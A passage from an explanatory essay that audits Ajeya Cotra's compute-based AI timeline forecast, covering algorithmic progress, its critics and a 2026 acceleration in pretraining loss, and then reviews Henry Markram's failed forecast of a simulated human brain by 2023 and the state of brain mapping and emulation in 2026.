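| Raw computing power | About 2.8-fold (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Correcting that input alone would raise growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and cut the wait in the example from 22 years to 13.

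Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 model, to do equally well, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system that nobody has built.

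Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 was made for a sensible reason, but it moved the estimate the wrong way and caused about a third of the error, measured on the same logarithmic scale. The rest came from the source itself. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods at the frontier of AI were improving much faster.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to about 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR reached a similar date with a simpler, eight-parameter model. METR's *Notes* page lists his February 2026 forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

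Crox's audit corrected the estimate of how much computing power will be available. The amount needed for human-level AI is still a guess, and nobody can check it until someone trains such a system. Alexander's impression is that the anchors are consistent with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. The new date also matches what many forecasters now expect, but their forecasts are not independent of it.

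After Alexander published his audit, the commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a further problem, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports. Cotra had assumed that trained systems would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, less efficient than the brain. She based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which provide little information about the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same efficiency penalty in 2000 or 2040. The year matters because the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020. At Cotra's own rate of 1.3-fold a year, twenty years of progress is a factor of about 190, nearly as large as the penalty.

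### The critics and how they fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method. He doubted that the brain's computation could be used to estimate what a machine would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, someone in 1900 could not have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by extrapolating engine power. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then.

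Alexander judges that no such new approach had appeared by 2026, since AI had improved mostly through more computation and steadily better methods. Yudkowsky's other conclusion, that 2050 was too late, looks much better, although it remains unsettled because AGI has not arrived. His doubts about the anchors mattered less than he thought. Removing every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

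The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model only restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, would continue. Enough decades of cheaper chips would make even the computing power in the evolution anchor affordable. This fairly described the model's later decades, but the trend continued through its first six years, and hardware prices were one of the inputs Cotra got nearly right. Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that her figure for algorithms, which turned out to cause most of the forecast's error, rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

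Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, came closest. Writing two years after Cotra and with more data, he expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used fixed halving times for hardware prices and algorithms instead of ranges. In the twelve-order example, varying algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year, with everything else unchanged, moves the date from 2042 to 2033. Cotra's published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Using ranges for the growth rates would have raised that figure.

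### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

The corrected rate of 3.0-fold a year is less certain than the audit makes it look. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, combining the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is much closer to the image-recognition result than to 3.0.

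Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times less than GPT-3. Many improvements help only large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times more efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design went into making very large runs possible at all, for example by keeping them stable.

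Some efficiency gains appear only at the frontier, so small-scale tests can miss them. The two factors in effective compute, raw power and algorithmic efficiency, are therefore not independent. If companies stopped building larger computers, they would lose the 3.6-fold growth in raw power and probably some of the 3.0-fold growth in efficiency too. A forecaster who assumes slower spending but unchanged algorithmic progress will get a date that is too early.

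### A break in the trend in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate how fast the leading companies' models were improving in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the company's own measurements of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over every word or word fragment in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

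OpenAI used its internal code as the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of e⁻⁰·⁹⁹, or 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, began producing important new results in mathematics.

Cotra, who now works at METR, and two colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

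This result is surprising for anyone who extrapolates from computing power. Under the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor and each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by less than the one before, so steady growth should make the line flatter. If the slow decline before 2026 reflected the industry's 10.7-fold growth in effective compute, a line seven times steeper would need growth of at least 10.7⁷, or more than ten million-fold a year, which is not believable. So OpenAI's pretraining had probably been progressing much more slowly than the industry average before 2026.

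In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, this backlog explains part of the line's steepness, and the line will flatten when the backlog runs out. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, which is compatible with gw's account. But the company adds that AI has already contributed to the design of its newest models, and thinks a rapid succession of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

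The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports concerns that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into fragments, and that the shape of the curve could be an artifact. He doubts that the shape is an artifact, but notes that the test text was small.

Before the break, much progress had not shown up in loss. Companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect this second stage. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

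| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The model with the lowest loss scored lower than two of the others. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Cotra's forecasting model had no separate term for a method that raises ability this much while leaving the pretrained model almost unchanged, so Yudkowsky's objection deserves a little more credit than Alexander gave it.

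Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. If the computing power used to train a model had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. But IT之家 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. These models include some of the strongest in the world, so computing power has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

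Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. METR then investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of this speedup.

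Nostalgebraist disagrees. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, he notes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. Progress should continue at the new pace if he is right, but it may keep accelerating if METR is right, because better models would produce better models.

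The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but about five months at the pace since February 2026. If the recent drop is mostly a backlog, the average pace over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5 is a better guide, and at that pace the fall would take about 15 months.

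The time needed to close the twelve-order gap also depends on the growth rate. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth covers 6.2 orders of magnitude and leaves 5.8. Closing the rest takes nearly six more years at that rate, under three if effective compute gains orders of magnitude twice as fast, and more than ten if growth drops back to 3.6-fold a year. Less than a year of data since the break is too little to choose between these rates. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

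## The plan to simulate a human brain by 2023

Henry Markram's date for a simulated human brain, like the AI forecasts based on computing power, came from extrapolating the growth of supercomputers. Markram also had a project with a large budget and dated intermediate steps, which make the forecast unusually easy to check. The forecast depended on computers becoming about a thousand times faster, which they did on time. It also depended on Markram's team working out how the brain's neurons connect without measuring every connection, which the team did not do in time.

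### Where the date came from

Markram became known in the 1990s for measuring how connections between living neurons strengthen and weaken. In 2005, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, he started the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. The project first set out to simulate a cortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres high. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that by 2008 the team had linked about 10,000 model neurons into such a column.

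The next year, in *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) told a TED audience that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it within 10 years", that is, by 2019. He said that if the project succeeded, he would send a hologram to speak at TED.

Markram's formal plans were more careful. The Human Brain Project's proposal to the European Union, submitted in October 2010, aimed mainly to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain. In his 2012 article, Markram wrote that scientists could be running the first simulations by the end of the decade, although the article's chart gave 2023. The online version, Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, ends with a warning that the goal could be achieved only with enough funding. After the project began in 2013, Markram said that it could simulate the brain within a decade,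 the same wait he had predicted in 2009.

The chart gave the size of each model, so we can calculate how fast the models had to grow.

| Year | Model | Neurons | Growth since the last step | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Single neuron | 1 | | |
| 2008 | One column | 10,000 | 10,000-fold | 2.7 months |
| 2011 | 100 columns | 1 million | 100-fold | 5.4 months |
| 2014 | Rodent brain | 100 million | 100-fold | 5.4 months |
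| 2023 | Human brain | 100 billion | 1,000-fold | 10.8 months |

From the 2008 column to the human brain is a ten million-fold increase in 15 years. The number of doublings is log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23.3, so each one could take

180 months / 23.3 ≈ 7.7 months.

Waldrop reports that Markram relied on computing speed doubling about every 18 months, which multiplies it roughly a thousand-fold in 15 years. The fastest supercomputer reached a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second) in 2008, so at that rate one would reach an exaflop (10¹⁸) in 2023. Markram thought an exaflop was enough to model a human brain cell by cell. This part of the forecast was accurate to within a year, since the American supercomputer Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022.

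The models still had to grow ten thousand times more than the fastest machines did. Blue Brain could close much of that gap by moving to a bigger computer, because in 2008 it was computing at teraflop speeds (10¹² operations per second). But going from one teraflop to one exaflop is only a million-fold gain, so the simulation would also have had to use at least ten times less computing per neuron or run at least ten times more slowly.

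### Deriving the wiring from rules

A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and critics objected that nobody could measure them all. Markram agreed. He planned instead to discover the rules by which a brain grows and have a computer apply them. Every fetus's brain develops from such rules, so in theory these rules contain all the information needed to start.

The team used the rat column as a test case, starting with results from some 20,000 experiments, including the three-dimensional shapes of neurons and recordings of their electrical behaviour. It sorted the cells into a few hundred types and worked out the mix of types in each of the cortex's six layers. Software then packed model neurons into a virtual cylinder, where their branches crossed at millions of points. A crossing could become a synapse only if real neurons of those types connect in that way. The team used equations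 to simulate the neurons' electrical activity, then stimulated the column and compared its response with experiments on living tissue. If the two disagreed, the researchers corrected the data or the rules. They rebuilt the column every week.

In 2013 Markram told National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* that the crucial information for simulating a whole brain was a complete list of which genes are active in which neurons. From this he expected to deduce the mix of cell types in each part of the brain and the electrical behaviour of each type. Because ethics limits experiments on people, his team planned to learn the rules for these deductions in rodents and then spot-check whether they held in humans.

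In the 2009 talk he offered some evidence that this could work. When his team moved the model neurons or replaced them with others, the individual connections changed, but the overall pattern of the circuit did not. If a brain's abilities depend mostly on that pattern, a simulation may need only typical wiring rather than a copy of a particular brain's wiring.

However, much of what a brain can do depends on what it has learned, and rules shared by a whole species cannot supply one person's memories or skills. Markram accepted this. His first whole-brain models would skip childhood and start at an arbitrary age, and they would be untrained even if the rules worked perfectly. Researchers would then have to connect them to a virtual body in a virtual environment and teach them.

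### Objections to the missing data

Sebastian Seung, whose criticism Scientific American printed in 2012, thought that Markram's rules for connecting neurons were wrong. He described Markram's method as a version of Peters' rule, which treats connections as random and assumes that a synapse forms with some fixed probability wherever the branches of two neurons touch. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung suspected that it survived only because nobody had a proper map of the cortex.

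Other neuroscientists doubted that anyone could find the right rules without first seeing some complete examples. One was Jeff Lichtman, interviewed in *In Silico* (Hutton, 2021), a documentary that followed Markram for a decade. He pointed out that nobody knew the full wiring of even one cortical neuron, and he could see no way to learn it except by looking.

Erin McKiernan, who builds models of single neurons, liked the idea of working up from the smallest parts but did not believe it could be done in ten years. She told National Geographic that for many neurons, researchers did not know which ion channels the cell had or how they worked together. Markram's models started from these channels, the molecular gates that produce a neuron's electrical signals.

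Simulating a nervous system requires both a wiring map and good models of the cells, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. Researchers had mapped the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons, but Seung noted in 2012 that nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, because they lacked good models of the cells. Blue Brain had detailed cell models, but its wiring was unreliable.

Markram told National Geographic that the available data was "a tiny, tiny fraction of what we need." He argued that measuring everything was unaffordable, so the challenge was to find the minimum set of measurements needed. A model that combined all existing results would expose gaps and contradictions in them. It would also predict some of the missing values, which new experiments could correct. He thought simpler models were no safer, because if a model leaves out the biology, nobody can tell whether it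 behaves like a brain for the right reasons.

This is a reasonable argument for building such a model, but it makes the 2023 date harder to defend. If researchers need the model to find out which measurements are missing, they cannot know in advance how long those measurements will take. Markram had decades of data from which to project the speed of computers, but no comparable data on how fast knowledge of the brain's wiring was growing.

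At a meeting in Bern in January 2012, critics judged the plan by Blue Brain's pace so far. Kevan Martin of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich pointed out that the simulated column had no input from sense organs and no output to the rest of the brain. He could not imagine anyone obtaining that level of detail for more than a few regions of the rodent brain within ten years, which proved a much better forecast for Markram's project than the chart.

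### How anyone would know that it worked

Seung also complained that Markram had no clear way to measure success until the whole brain was finished. Researchers could give a Turing test to a complete simulation but not to a fragment of cortex. When Hutton described the activity he had seen in the model, Seung asked how anybody would have known if it was wrong.

The 2010 proposal's answer was to compare the behaviour of model cells, circuits and brains with experimental data at each stage. Blue Brain reported an early success of this kind. After a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, signals spread through the column and oscillated between its layers, as they do in slices of living brain, although nobody had programmed this behaviour into the model.

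The result is weak evidence for Markram's detailed approach, because much cruder models do similar things. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) notes that large networks produce spontaneous waves whether or not their neurons are realistic. He also cites an analysis by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who concluded that the fine detail of Blue Brain's circuit probably made no difference to some of its key predictions.

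The same problem had already come up in 2009, a few months after Markram's talk, when the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat brain. Modha had claimed to simulate a mouse brain in 2007. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the cat announcement was "a scam" and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation", and sent copies to reporters.

The two men meant different things by "simulation". Modha's claim was about scale, and his model neurons were fairly simple. Markram divided each neuron into hundreds of interacting electrical compartments and thought that a network without such detail did not deserve to be called a brain. In 2008 he had told Lehrer, in *Out of the Blue*, that only his model was "totally biologically accurate". Seung thought the letter cast doubt on both projects. He argued that anyone can run a huge number of equations and call them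 a brain, so Markram also needed to prove his case.

In November 2012 IBM presented a model with 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. By neuron count, it passed the last step on Markram's chart eleven years early. It averaged about 190 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,100 in a human brain. National Geographic reported that the model did "not very much".

That same month Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo unveiled Spaun, a model with just 2.5 million simple neurons. Spaun could copy lists of numbers and do basic arithmetic, and like people it remembered the start and end of a list best. IBM's model was the largest, Blue Brain's had the most biological detail, and Spaun reproduced the most behaviour. Markram's chart measured progress by size, even though he argued against IBM that size meant little.

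### The award and the revolt

In December 2009 the European Union announced it would put about €1 billion into each of two ten-year "flagship" research projects. Markram had served on the advisory group that endorsed the scheme. In January 2013 the Human Brain Project won one of the two awards, and the other went to research on graphene.

Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that the European Commission appointed a jury of 25 experts, few of them neuroscientists, to choose the winners, and never published the jurors' names. The Commission wanted to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing, and a simulated brain suited that purpose. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, recalled that applicants were pressured to make their plans sound more exciting, until even the scientists repeated the bigger promises.

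Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The competition therefore rewarded an early date, but it cannot be the only reason Markram set one, because he had promised a simulated brain within ten years several months before the European Union announced the awards.

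Work on the project began in October 2013. Markram and the two other members of its executive committee then cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission criticising the project's science and management, and the number of signatures soon passed 800.

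A mediation committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. In its report, published in March 2015, the committee found that Markram sat on all the project's advisory boards and also reported to them. It also blamed the project for raising unrealistic expectations about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The project's board of directors had already voted in February to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. Markram lost his place in the leadership but continued to run Blue Brain.

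Markram thought that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". He may have been right, but his forecast depended on data from laboratories all over the world, and many of the people who could supply it thought the plan was a mistake.

### The rat reconstruction of 2015

In October 2015 Blue Brain published its first major result, a model of a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand. According to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, the model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. More than 80 researchers in 12 countries had worked on it.

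The chart had set 2014 as the deadline for a complete rodent brain. The model published a year after that deadline contained about one neuron for every 6,500 in a rat's brain, which Markram estimated to have 200 million. The team said it had already simulated a much larger model by early 2012, with 100 linked columns and about a million neurons in total. But Markram had published no comprehensive peer-reviewed account of Blue Brain's findings before 2015, so outsiders could not examine the earlier work in the same way.

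European money began to arrive only in October 2013, which explains part of the delay but not a gap of several thousand-fold. Between the column of 2008 and the reconstruction of 2015, the number of neurons roughly tripled, which is one doubling every 51 months instead of every eight months. At that rate, reaching 100 billion neurons would take another 93 years. This is not a serious forecast, because the team had spent those years adding detail more than cells, but it is close to Koch's remark to Hutton that such promises might come true in a "century or something".

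Despite its detail, the reconstruction left out blood vessels, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns. Markram called the reconstruction a first draft. He said simulating the movement of a whisker produced the same results as real experiments, and that researchers could alter the model in ways that would be difficult in an animal. Eliasmith replied that the model was far more complicated than the simple effects it reproduced.

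The model also cast doubt on the computing estimate. Markram said that it ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds and that a human brain would need a billion times more. That comes to

(10⁹ / 0.000025) × 10⁹ = 4 × 10²² calculations per second,

which is 40,000 times the exaflop he had thought sufficient in 2012. An exaflop machine would need about 11 hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

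His "billion times" may have been loose, because the human brain has only about 2.8 million times as many neurons as the model. Scaling by neurons alone gives about 10²⁰ calculations per second, and simulating one second would then take nearly two minutes. Slow simulations can still be useful for research, and one early Blue Brain run took eight hours to cover four seconds. But Markram also wanted the simulated brain to control robots and learn from experience, and at that speed one year of experience would take more than a century.

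### A longer roadmap

In 2007 a workshop in Oxford considered what it would take to copy a human brain into software, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They estimated that emulating a brain at the level of its cells' electrical behaviour would take about 10²² operations per second, close to the figure implied by Markram's 2015 remarks. If that level of detail was enough, they expected human emulation to be possible before the middle of the century. Their forecast, which depended on biology as well as hardware, was up to 27 years later than Markram's.

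Like Markram, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that one could reproduce a brain without understanding how it works. They thought it would be enough to know all the relevant parts, how they connect and how each responds to its neighbours. But they planned to get this information by scanning a particular brain in fine detail, which Markram hoped to avoid.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) was presented as a speculative first draft. It followed a principle from the computer scientist Nick Szabo that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its main uncertainties and the experiments that would reduce them. Markram's chart listed only larger and larger models. It could have included a test of the wiring rules, such as predicting the connections in a small block of cortex and then mapping the block to check the prediction. A failed prediction would have been a warning years before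 2023.

### From a simulated brain to EBRAINS

After the mediation, the Human Brain Project restored cognitive neuroscience and concentrated on tools that many researchers could use. It combined its computing platforms into one, EBRAINS, which offers brain maps, data, models and access to supercomputers. Frégnac, a member of the project, describes a gradual shift from building a full digital brain to building databases that let scientists zoom in and out. He says the shift began in the project's first phase, when its managers redefined the project's deliverables as computing infrastructure.

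The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It had received €607 million, about three fifths of the promised €1 billion. The European Union supplied €406 million of this, according to Scientific American, which leaves €201 million from other sources. The official review attributes the full €607 million to the EU, probably by mistake, since the original budget relied on member states and other institutions for a large share.

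That review, by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, is much more favourable than the press coverage. The panel of five researchers, working for the European Commission, considered the project's specific objective to be a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience and found that it had delivered one. They particularly praised an atlas that maps more than 200 brain areas and allows for differences between individual brains. They also praised the project for opening two brain-inspired computers to outside researchers. One of the computers, BrainScaleS, runs networks of artificial neurons 10,000 times faster than biological ones.

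The project produced more than 3,000 publications and exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The panel noted that it did especially well on the number of institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. Such targets measure whether scientists find the platform useful. That is a fair test of infrastructure, but it has little to do with Markram's forecast.

Pipa and colleagues were more cautious about simulation itself. They judged that work linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour was still at an early stage. They also wrote that the project's whole-brain models could not yet represent processes such as cognition, and that most researchers lacked the computing resources to simulate a large brain model cell by cell.

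Critics inside and outside the project wanted more for the money. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," Frégnac told Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the protest letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. Neither the panel nor the critics found the complete simulation on Markram's chart. They disagree less than they seem to, because the panel was assessing a research platform and the critics wanted a new understanding of the brain.

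The forecast was badly wrong about how soon wiring rules would work. By 2015, progress was already thousands of times behind the chart, and the arrival of an exaflop computer in 2022 did not close the gap. The failure does not prove that wiring rules could never work, because the project stopped pursuing that simulation long before 2023.

The project's most promising medical work, on epilepsy, used almost the opposite of Markram's method. For patients whose seizures do not respond to drugs, researchers build a model of each patient's brain from scans and recordings of seizures. The model uses a few equations to represent the combined activity of each brain region, rather than simulating individual neurons. A French clinical trial that began in 2019 recruited 356 patients to test whether such models help surgeons find where seizures start.

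## What brain simulations and brain maps achieved by 2026

Other groups continued to map and simulate brains after the Human Brain Project ended. By December 2026, researchers had mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain and run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain has. The fly brain is tiny, though, and the largest simulations use mostly random connections, so nobody has run a large simulation using a brain's mapped wiring. Nobody has emulated a whole brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

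### Wiring, activity and a model

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that combines them.

The map, or connectome, comes from a dead brain. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from image to image, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to proofread the result.

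Recording neural activity requires a living animal. In calcium imaging, the usual method for large numbers of cells, genetically modified neurons glow when they are active. A microscope can film many of them at once, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every signal. Electrodes are fast enough but record at most a few thousand neurons.

The model is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each connection. Researchers tune these numbers until the model matches some of the recordings, then test it on activity or behaviour they held back.

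| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten maps | About half of the neurons | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, once a second | Holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Upper third of the brain | Responses in feeding and grooming |
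| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, twice a second | Responses of visual cortex to images |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas in patients | Slow brain-scan signals at rest |

In a revised summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a whole-brain recording as one that covers at least 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. Nobody has made such a recording in any animal.

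The worm's first connectome dates from 1986, but researchers still cannot emulate the animal. Poor models of its cells are only part of the reason. In one experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, a team activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they do not touch. The wiring also differs between two worms of the same age, by as many as 40% to 50% of the connections in some cases.

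Better recordings would help, but a crawling worm bends and swings its head too much for software to follow every cell. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how errors shrank as data increased.

The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, has 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body that crawls towards a chemical. Its developers chose the connection strengths to reproduce recorded activity, so matching those recordings is weak evidence that the model works the way the worm does. The crawling is a better test, but it is only one of the worm's behaviours.

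### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has fully mapped. The FlyWire map of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When one neuron fires, its effect on another is

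effect = s × n × W.

Here n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of a single synapse. The team took n from the map, s from earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and the neurons' electrical properties from published studies. They only had to fit W, which is the same for every synapse in the model. They set W so that strong stimulation of the sugar sensors made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

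The researchers then used the model to predict what would happen if they activated or silenced other neurons involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. They compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

This result is less impressive if most of the tested neurons had no effect, because someone who always predicted "no effect" would also have scored well. Findings made with the model are stronger evidence. Its simulations indicated that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, and a second team used it to identify different circuits that make a fly stop walking.

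Henry Markram had argued that a brain model needed highly detailed neurons, and planned to infer the wiring. Shiu's team instead used measured wiring and very simple neurons, and predicted two behaviours fairly well. A separate model of how flies see motion also depended strongly on having the correct connections and signs. This suggests that accurate wiring matters more than detailed neurons for some reflexes, though this may not hold for learning or larger brains.

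Shiu's model is still far from an emulation. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, it cannot learn, and it has no hormones or body. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. In a living fly, the same circuit has to work while the rest of the brain is active. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 review that described the results as encouraging, so that judgement is not independent.

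### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The best-known mammalian map covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the live mouse over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. It then sliced and imaged the same tissue, so the dataset includes both the activity and the wiring of many of the cells.

The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses among them. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons, the fibres that carry outgoing signals, of just over 1,700 neurons, or about 1.4% of the total. With so few axons proofread, the map was already useful for studying particular cells, but nobody could yet use it to build a reliable model of the whole volume like the one Shiu's team built for the fly.

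Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, without giving it any information about the real connections between neurons. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to particular orientations and positions, much as real neurons do. This shows that a model can match a brain's activity without reproducing how the brain works.

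A zebrafish larva will probably provide the first nearly complete data on both wiring and activity in a single vertebrate's brain. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours during nine tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

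### Simulations on the largest computers

Blue Brain's 2024 model of rat cortex had 4.2 million neurons, far short of the 100 million on Markram's chart for 2014. The neuron count had grown about 135-fold since the 2015 reconstruction, doubling about every 15 months. That was much faster than before 2015, but only half the pace the chart required. The team still inferred the connections between neurons instead of measuring them.

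In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, presented a larger detailed model that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Dueweke (2025), writing for the institute, describes a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each simulated neuron, like Markram's, consists of many interacting compartments. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the model takes 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

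GeekWire reports that the data came from two Allen Institute databases, one on cell types and one on connectivity. No one has mapped every connection in a mouse's cortex, so the team had to assume which individual cells connect. The model also leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains seven in eight of a mouse's neurons, and it did not reproduce any behaviour. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it "a technical milestone", which is a fair description.

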